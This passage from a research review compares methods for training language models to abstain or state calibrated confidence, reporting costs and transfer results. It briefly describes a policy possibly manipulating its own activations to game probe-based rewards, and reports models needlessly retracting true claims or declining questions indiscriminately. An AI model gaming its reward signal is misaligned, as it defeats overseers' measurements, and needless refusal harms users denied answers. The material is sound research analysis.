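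If the probes ran on the policy's own activations, the policy might learn to change those activations to raise its score without becoming more truthful. Prasad and colleagues therefore ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the policy's text, so the policy can raise its score only by changing what it writes.

Computing the rewards with probes cost about 3,800 dollars over the first 300 training steps. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search would have cost about 344,000 dollars for the same work, or 90 times as much. Each step had 32,768 scored interventions, so each probe score cost about 0.04 cents and each Gemini judgement would have cost about 3.5 cents.

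This comparison leaves out the cost of making the probes. Gemini had checked nearly 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 retractions and corrections. If each of those requests also cost 3.5 cents, the labels cost about 58,000 dollars. They may have cost more, since a batch of ten claims takes longer to check than one correction. With this estimate included, the whole project would still have cost less than a fifth of what using Gemini for the rewards would have cost, and the probes can be reused in further runs.

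Updating the policy also took a lot of computing. At $6N$ operations per token and about 3,500 tokens per training sequence, the 360 steps come to roughly 34 petaflop/s-days, assuming no savings from shared text. That is more than half of what InstructGPT's PPO training took, although this model has only a fifteenth as many parameters.

Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations, but most of that reduction depends on running the probes while the model answers users. Without them, the trained model made 10% fewer false claims than the original, about 15.8 per answer instead of 17.5, while making as many claims overall. Another 35 percentage points came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which led to fewer false claims in the rest of the text. The last 13 points came from the corrections themselves.

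The untrained model already reduced errors by about 31% with the same probes and inserted corrections. Supervised fine-tuning on the graded examples raised the reduction to 39%, and reinforcement learning to about 57%. Reinforcement learning therefore did better than fine-tuning on the same data, although the fine-tuning result comes from a single run. After reinforcement learning, sampling 32 candidate corrections for each suspicious claim and keeping the best raised the reduction only to 58%, so nearly all the extra sampling was wasted.

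After training, the model almost never kept a true claim that the probe had wrongly flagged, whereas the original model kept such claims about 40% of the time. This happened because keeping a claim always earned zero reward, even if the claim was true. The probe raised about one false alarm per answer, so a typical answer now contained one needless retraction or correction. In about 3% of answers, an early mistaken correction disrupted the rest of the answer. For example, one answer contained a description of a real court case followed by repeated denials of having heard of it.

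Gemini both labelled the training data and judged the results, so the trained model may partly have learned Gemini's mistakes. The cheapest alternative, tried in an earlier version of the project, was to have Gemma grade its own corrections in words, but training on those grades made the model hallucinate more.

### Whether online training is worth the extra work

PPO and GRPO are slow because they train online, with the current model continually writing new answers. Wei and colleagues compared online training with DPO on CRAG, using Llama 3.1 8B with documents from a search. For repeated DPO, they started from the model produced by the first DPO run, then built new preference pairs and trained again, four times in all.

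| Training | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 48.8% |
| DPO | 43.7% | 50.5% |
| Repeated DPO, round 1 | 40.9% | 53.8% |
| Repeated DPO, round 2 | 39.8% | 56.1% |
| Repeated DPO, round 3 | 29.5% | 57.5% |
| Repeated DPO, round 4 | 33.9% | 52.9% |
| GRPO with the ternary reward | 19.4% | 56.6% |

A single run of DPO did not reduce errors. The third repetition removed a third of them, but the fourth undid part of the gain, so a developer would have to test the model after every repetition to know when to stop. GRPO removed another ten wrong answers per 100 questions and lost only one correct answer.

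Wei and colleagues credit this to online training, but the two methods also used different training signals. In the DPO pairs, "I don't know" was preferred to a wrong answer only if the model had failed the question in all 256 earlier attempts. If it had answered correctly even once, the question counted as known, and no pair trained the model to abstain on it. The ternary reward favours abstaining over a wrong answer on every question.

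Another of their experiments nearly separates the two causes. They ran GRPO with a binary reward that used the same list of unknown questions, giving +1 for abstaining on those and −1 for abstaining on the rest. This gave 30.6% wrong and 58.0% correct, almost the same as the third round of repeated DPO. On this evidence, the last ten points came mainly from the ternary reward, and online training had no advantage over the best round of DPO. These are single runs, but the averages over all four sets of questions also show no advantage for online training, with 38.3% wrong for this version of GRPO and 31.7% for the third round of DPO.

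On long answers, however, GRPO reduced the share of wrong claims by more than twice as much as DPO did when Chen, Asai and colleagues trained on VeriScore. Both methods used the same signal, so online training probably does help on some tasks.

DPO did not clearly need less computation than GRPO on CRAG. Generating 256 answers to a question takes $512N$ operations per token of answer length, as much as six passes of GRPO with groups of eight. The ternary reward does not require generating these answers in advance. DPO saves computation only when its pairs come from a few samples, such as the ten biographies per person that Tian and colleagues used.

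How much a developer should pay for fewer errors depends on how many questions the model will answer. Suppose online training with the ternary reward costs 10,000 dollars more than repeated DPO, including the search for good settings. If a service answers a million questions like those in CRAG, the ten-point difference means about 100,000 fewer wrong answers, and avoiding each one costs about ten cents. For a firm with 10,000 questions, avoiding each error would cost about ten dollars, and a filter or a better search system might be a better use of the money.

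## Whether the gains carry over to new subjects and tasks

Nobody can train a model on every question users will ask, so a cautious model is much more useful if its caution extends to questions unlike those in its training data. Training could teach a model to judge how likely each answer is to be right, whatever the subject. Or it could teach the model only which kinds of questions are hard in one dataset, for example that its answers about recent events are usually wrong.

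A test on unfamiliar questions has to measure both how often the model hedges and whether it hedges on the questions it would otherwise get wrong, because a model can make fewer errors just by declining questions at random.

### New questions of the same kind

Wei and colleagues trained their models only on CRAG but also tested them on three other sets of short factual questions (Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue). HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions require combining several facts. The table shows results per 100 questions for Llama 3.1 8B, trained with either the binary or the ternary reward and given documents from a search. The last column estimates how many correct answers the binary model would have lost by withholding the same number of answers at random.

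| Test | Binary reward: correct / wrong | Ternary reward: correct / wrong | Correct answers lost | Loss from random abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 60.3 / 39.5 | 56.6 / 19.4 | 3.7 | 14.5 |
| Natural Questions | 59.5 / 40.5 | 53.7 / 24.9 | 5.8 | 12.7 |
| HotpotQA | 62.9 / 37.0 | 52.3 / 14.9 | 10.6 | 20.6 |
| MuSiQue | 26.1 / 73.7 | 15.0 / 15.9 | 11.1 | 18.0 |

Errors fell sharply on all four tests, but the model was worse at choosing when to abstain on the three new tests than on CRAG. On CRAG, its abstentions lost about a quarter as many correct answers as random abstention would have. The share was about half on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and about 60% on MuSiQue. The four tests ranked in the same order for Llama without documents and for Qwen2.5-7B with and without them. In the worst case, Qwen without documents abstained on 91% of MuSiQue questions and lost 9.6 correct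 answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.0 for random abstention.

R-Tuning fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" to questions it got wrong before training. When Qwen had no documents, R-Tuning made fewer errors than the ternary reward on all three new tests, but it also gave fewer correct answers on Natural Questions. There it answered 12.6% of questions wrongly and 11.7% correctly, compared with 25.0% and 23.5% for the ternary reward. If a correct answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, both methods score slightly below a model that refuses everything on Natural Questions and MuSiQue, and the ternary reward is clearly better on HotpotQA. In the other three combinations of model and setting, the ternary reward made fewer errors than R-Tuning on every test.

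Transfer is easier when the model judges a supplied text instead of its own memory. *GRACE* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach models to abstain when the supplied evidence is insufficient. Models trained on one dataset and tested on another were on average only 2 percentage points less accurate than models trained and tested on the same dataset.

The difficulty of the training questions also affects how well the gains carry over. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions about who held a position or was married to someone at a given time. Training on easy questions gave slightly better results than training on hard ones when the model was tested on hard questions (29.8% exact matches compared with 26.7%), and much better results when it was tested on easy ones (42.7% compared with 27.9%). Zhou and colleagues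 suggest that a small model earns too few useful rewards on hard questions to learn much from them.

### New subjects

Damani and colleagues ran a broader test of RLCR, the method that rewards a model for stating its true chance of being right. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA and tested it on six other datasets covering trivia, obscure facts, science, common sense and mathematics. The table compares results on HotpotQA with the average over the six. The last column, AUROC, measures how reliably the model gives correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

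| Source of the confidence | Calibration error: HotpotQA → other six | AUROC: HotpotQA → other six |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 53 → 40 points | 54% → 54% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 37 → 46 points | 50% → 50% |
| Its answer probability | 36 → 42 points | 72% → 60% |
| Linear probe | 10 → 38 points | 55% → 53% |
| Separate classifier | 7 → 24 points | 66% → 58% |
| RLCR | 3 → 21 points | 69% → 68% |

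Ordinary reinforcement learning left the model worse calibrated on the six new datasets than it was before training. RLCR halved the original calibration error to 21 points, which is still large. It ranked answers about as well on the new datasets as on HotpotQA, whereas answer probability and the separate classifier became much less useful.

The averages hide large differences between the datasets. The next table lists them in order of how often the RLCR model was right.

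| Test | Accuracy | Calibration error before training | After ordinary training | After RLCR | AUROC after RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12% | 81 | 88 | 34 | 60% |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 42% | 51 | 60 | 16 | 55% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 45% | 49 | 61 | 19 | 72% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 61% | 37 | 38 | 6 | 73% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86% | 22 | 20 | 20 | 74% |
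| CommonsenseQA (common sense) | 91% | 0 | 9 | 30 | 73% |

RLCR's calibration error was lowest on TriviaQA, where the model's accuracy of 61% was close to its 62% on HotpotQA. The error was larger on both easier and harder tests. If the model was overconfident throughout SimpleQA and underconfident throughout CommonsenseQA, its average stated confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA. Its accuracy on the two tests differed by 79 points. The model had apparently learned a level of confidence that suited HotpotQA and adjusted it too little on other tests.

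Damani and colleagues point out that the ordinarily trained model is well calibrated on CommonsenseQA only by coincidence, because it is almost always highly confident and is right about 90% of the time on this test. This is a fair defence of RLCR, but the RLCR model still has a calibration error of 30 points, which is a problem for users because the model presents many correct answers as doubtful.

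One SimpleQA question asks who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The correct answer is Annick Bricaud. The ordinarily trained model named Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. The RLCR model also gave a wrong name, David W. Schiedek, but noted that this was not a well-known figure in oceanography and gave a confidence of 25%. In this example, RLCR training on HotpotQA made the model less confident in its wrong answer but did not teach it the correct one.

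RLCR also improved calibration in other models. On the six new datasets, OLMo-2-7B had a calibration error of 20 points after RLCR, compared with 48 after ordinary training. For Qwen3-8B, the errors were 17 and 29 points, respectively.

Training on mathematics instead of HotpotQA gave similar but weaker results. The calibration error, averaged over five datasets outside mathematics, was 25 points after RLCR and 49 after ordinary training. The separate classifier's AUROC fell from 78% on mathematical solutions to 55% on the new subjects, probably because it had learned what a faulty mathematical solution looks like.

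The version of RLCR that first learned from written analyses of uncertainty had the lowest calibration error outside mathematics, 18 points, but its accuracy there was 44%, compared with 51% for plain RLCR. This was partly because the model often found the right answer while reasoning, then put an unrelated number in the space for the final answer. Adding a sentence to the prompt telling it not to do this raised its accuracy to 50%.

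### Why RLCR transfers better than a classifier

Damani and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The first is that the model reasons about its uncertainty before it states its confidence. The second is that the model keeps improving during reinforcement learning, so its confidence has to keep adapting, which may teach it something more robust than a fixed set of labelled answers would. The third is that a single model produces both the answer and the confidence estimate, so it can use the same internal information for both.

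Reasoning about uncertainty explains some of the RLCR model's better calibration on the six new datasets, but most of the improvement remains without it. The model's calibration error rose from 21 points to 26 when it was told to skip its analysis of uncertainty. The ordinarily trained model's error fell from 46 to 39 when it was asked to add one.

The run that rewarded only the analysis and stated confidence of an already trained model gives weak evidence for the second explanation over the third. The model's answers had stopped improving, and although it also used the same network for answers and confidence, it ranked answers on the new datasets with an AUROC of only 57%. But it ranked answers no better on HotpotQA itself, so the method may have worked poorly everywhere.

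If a model ranks its answers well but is poorly calibrated on a new subject, the problem is relatively easy to fix, whatever the cause. A developer can use a few hundred questions with known answers from that subject to choose a new confidence cut-off, without retraining the model. A new cut-off is much less useful if the model can't rank its answers.

### Questions that depend on memory

Ranking answers is especially hard for obscure facts. He and colleagues trained their RLEC models, which follow a target accuracy stated in the prompt, on mathematics and HotpotQA. They tested ten targets from 0% to 90% and measured how far, on average, the accuracy of the answers given fell below the target. In their net score for target $t$, a correct answer scores $1-t$ points, a wrong answer $-t$ and an abstention zero. The table shows the results for the 30-billion-parameter model, with net scores per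 100 questions.

| Test | Accuracy when answering everything | Shortfall: ordinary training → RLEC | Net score: ordinary training → RLEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95% | 0.0 → 0.0 points | 50.4 → 50.4 |
| MATH-500 | 79% | 1.4 → 0.3 points | 32.9 → 35.3 |
| AIME 2024 (hard competition mathematics) | 27% | 22.1 → 0.0 points | −16.9 → 9.1 |
| HotpotQA | 67% | 3.8 → 0.9 points | 22.2 → 25.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (science and health) | 77% | 2.0 → 0.2 points | 30.0 → 33.6 |
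| GPQA | 47% | 10.8 → 7.2 points | 2.6 → 11.2 |
| AA-Omniscience | 20% | 26.5 → 20.9 points | −19.8 → −1.5 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 8% | 37.2 → 36.8 points | −30.9 → −13.2 |

The model met every target on AIME, but on SimpleQA-Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, its shortfall was almost the same as after ordinary training. Its net score on SimpleQA-Verified rose by nearly 18 points, so it must have declined many more questions, especially at high targets. But the answers it still gave were right only about 9% of the time on average, barely more than the 8% it achieved by answering everything. The model had therefore learned to decline obscure questions more often, but not to identify the ones it would get wrong.

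He and colleagues say that errors on such tests usually come from missing knowledge, which leaves less room to separate questions the model can answer from those it can't. Low accuracy alone doesn't explain the failure. The model was right on only 27% of the AIME problems, and its accuracy on AA-Omniscience was not much lower, at 20%, yet it missed the targets there by an average of 21 points.

Two other differences could explain the gap. The model was trained on mathematics but not on recalling obscure facts, and a mathematical solution gives it much more to check, such as a contradiction between two steps, than a half-remembered name does. Giving the model more room to reason did not help much with recall. When He and colleagues quadrupled the text length available during training and testing, accuracy on AIME rose from 27% to 39%, but the shortfall on SimpleQA-Verified fell only from 36.8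 to 35.8 points.

RLEC transferred to targets not used in training. The highest training target was 90%, but on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 the model continued to abstain more often as the target rose to 95%, with no sudden change in behaviour.

Wu and colleagues also trained a model only on mathematics, then tested it on the obscure facts in SimpleQA. Their averaged reward is mathematically the same as RLCR's, so their results are worth comparing with those of Damani and colleagues.

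| Model and training | Accuracy | Calibration error: before → after | AUROC: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 12% | 81 → 34 points | 50% → 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 12% | 81 → 54 points | 50% → 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, written analyses and mathematics | 11% | 81 → 40 points | 50% → 60% |
| Qwen3-4B (Wu), mathematics | 6% | 82 → 46 points | 56% → 70% |

Wu and colleagues regard their result as proof that a model can learn calibration independently of factual knowledge. The improvement in ranking is substantial, and it can't come from better factual knowledge, because accuracy did not rise. But the same reward and the same kind of training data barely improved the ranking of the older Qwen2.5-7B. The starting models differ in ways that could matter, since the older one had received only pretraining.

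The transferred skill was also of limited practical use. The 4-billion-parameter model had a calibration error of 46 points and an accuracy of 6%, so its average stated confidence must still have been about 50%. Wu and colleagues report that a rule withholding answers below 50% confidence would make the right decision on 54% of the questions. Refusing every question would be the right decision on 94%. Under the 50% rule, the model would still give at least 40 wrong answers per 100 questions.

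The comparison with leading commercial models needs a similar qualification, because the small model did not match all of them. Its calibration error was close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 45 points but much worse than Grok 4's 31 and GPT-5's 10. Its confidence scores separated correct from incorrect answers better than Gemini's and slightly better than Grok's, but less well than GPT-5's, which had an AUROC of 84%.

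The value model from ordinary PPO training had been the best calibrated option in mathematics, but on SimpleQA its calibration error was 67 points, much worse than that of the trained confidence statements. Its AUROC was 73%, slightly better than theirs. A developer could therefore still use it to rank answers, but not to estimate reliably how likely each answer is to be correct.

Training on questions that test memory seems to help. In 2025, Wang and colleagues included TriviaQA when training their two small models, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. On SimpleQA, wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0% for Qwen3-4B, while correct ones fell from 2.7% to 1.8%. For MiMo, wrong answers fell from 51.1% to 14.2% and correct ones rose from 1.9% to 2.2%. Among the answers the models gave, the share that was correct rose from about 4% to 12% for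 Qwen and 13% for MiMo, whereas declining at random would have left that share unchanged.

The result is also consistent with the reward, which favors answering when the chance of being right exceeds 10%. The models learned from several other kinds of question at the same time, so the improvement may not all come from training on trivia. Still, they were better at choosing which questions about obscure facts to answer than RLEC was with a much larger model.

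### New kinds of task

A tendency to answer can also carry over from training. Zhou and colleagues used questions about dates, each paired with a text, and some had no answer. One asked who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, although she had divorced in 1965. The researchers first fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on worked examples, then applied GRPO. The model earned 1 point for recognising an unanswerable question, 2 for answering an answerable one perfectly, and nothing for any wrong decision.

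They then tested the model on other tasks that included unanswerable questions: reading comprehension (SQuAD), general knowledge (MMLU) and choosing a plausible continuation of a text (HellaSwag). The table shows how many of the unanswerable questions it declined to answer.

| Test | Unanswerable questions | Before training | After ordinary fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
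| SQuAD | 1,531 | 1,266 | 1,052 | 11 |
| MMLU | 240 | 18 | 28 | 8 |
| HellaSwag | 240 | 36 | 43 | 5 |

After training, the model almost never declined to answer. The number of answerable SQuAD questions it wrongly declined also fell, from 1,047 to 4, so it had become less cautious in general.

This is unsurprising given the reward. Only 12.4% of the easier training questions had no answer. If the model can't identify these questions, abstaining increases its expected reward only when its expected score on an answerable question is below about 0.14 points out of 2. When Zhou and colleagues raised the share of unanswerable questions to half, the model always abstained.

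In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao trained models on mathematics with a tenth of the problems made unanswerable. The larger models then declined most unanswerable factual questions. The reward in the other study also changed behaviour on new tasks, but it made the model answer more. Neither result is good evidence that the models learned to recognise unanswerable questions of every kind.

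The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the task. When Wang and colleagues removed the instruction to admit ignorance, their model stopped declining unanswerable questions. They recommend including this instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. That is a simple fix for a chatbot, but the result suggests that the model had learned to follow an instruction in certain circumstances rather than to check its answers in general.

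For agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, the available evidence concerns separate programs that estimate confidence. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes one trained on records of agents working on seven datasets and tested on GAIA, a separate set of complex tasks. Its calibration error on GAIA was 12 points, compared with 14 for a version trained on GAIA itself, so training on varied tasks can work better than training only on the target set. Transfer between individual datasets worked best when the tasks required similar kinds of thinking.

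*BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) found a clearer limit to transfer in robot control. Its developers trained a program on seven of ten tasks to decide when a robot should not act. The promised cap on violations held for two of the remaining three. On the hardest, which involved ketchup, the median violation rate was 9.4%, compared with 6.1% when that task was included in training. The developers conclude that a fundamentally new and difficult task requires recalibration. Neither of these programs changes the model through feedback, so they show that the signals behind confidence can transfer but leave open whether RLHF-style training will use them.

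### From short answers to long ones

A model can answer or decline a short question, but when writing a biography it can also leave out one doubtful date and keep the rest. Training a model to decline short questions won't necessarily teach it to do this.

Wang and colleagues report that caution learned from short questions spread to long answers. After training, Qwen3-4B declined about 30% of requests for biographies and MiMo about 20%. But the training also rewarded long answers without errors, so the models may have learned to decline biographies from that reward instead. Training only on short questions would show whether the caution spreads by itself.

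The share of Qwen's responses counted as free of errors rose from 5% to 44%, but this includes refusals to write a biography at all. If 30% of the responses were refusals, only about 14% were biographies without a mistake. That is still an improvement, but most of the increase came from refusals.

All the long training questions without a supplied text came from TriviaQA. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this narrow source may limit how far the results extend to other subjects and styles of question.

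### Recognising hard questions or knowing one's own gaps

Models easily carried over a general level of caution from their training data to new subjects, even when it didn't suit the new questions. For example, models trained with RLCR expressed needless doubt on CommonsenseQA, and models trained with RLEC refused questions indiscriminately on SimpleQA-Verified.

The ability to choose the right questions to answer also carries over, but less reliably. RLCR ranked answers about as well on new datasets as on HotpotQA, and the models trained on CRAG remained somewhat selective elsewhere. A general sense of which questions are hard would produce much the same results on TriviaQA, even if a model didn't know the gaps in its own memory. It would help much less on SimpleQA, where the questions are all obscure, and RLCR and RLEC both chose poorly there.

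The most direct evidence on this point is still Kadavath and colleagues' comparison of two models trained on different text. Each model showed only a slight ability to identify gaps in its own knowledge. The comparison did not test whether rewarding models for expressing confidence honestly strengthens that ability or extends it to new subjects.

An experiment with invented facts could separate the two abilities. Researchers would make up birthdays for several thousand fictional people, then teach half of them to one copy of a model and the other half to a second copy. Every birthday would be equally obscure, so neither copy could tell the halves apart by how difficult the questions seemed. The researchers would then train both copies with the same reward for honest confidence, using only unrelated questions, and test each copy on all the birthdays.

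If each copy became better at distinguishing the birthdays it had learned from those it had not, the reward would have trained it to detect gaps in its memory. If both copies instead became less confident about every birthday, only the tendency to hedge would have transferred. The researchers would also need two copies that learned the birthdays without the reward, because a model may already be more confident about facts it has learned. Running the experiment once with mathematics and once with trivia as the unrelated subject would show whether a model needs practice at recalling facts before it can detect gaps in its memory.
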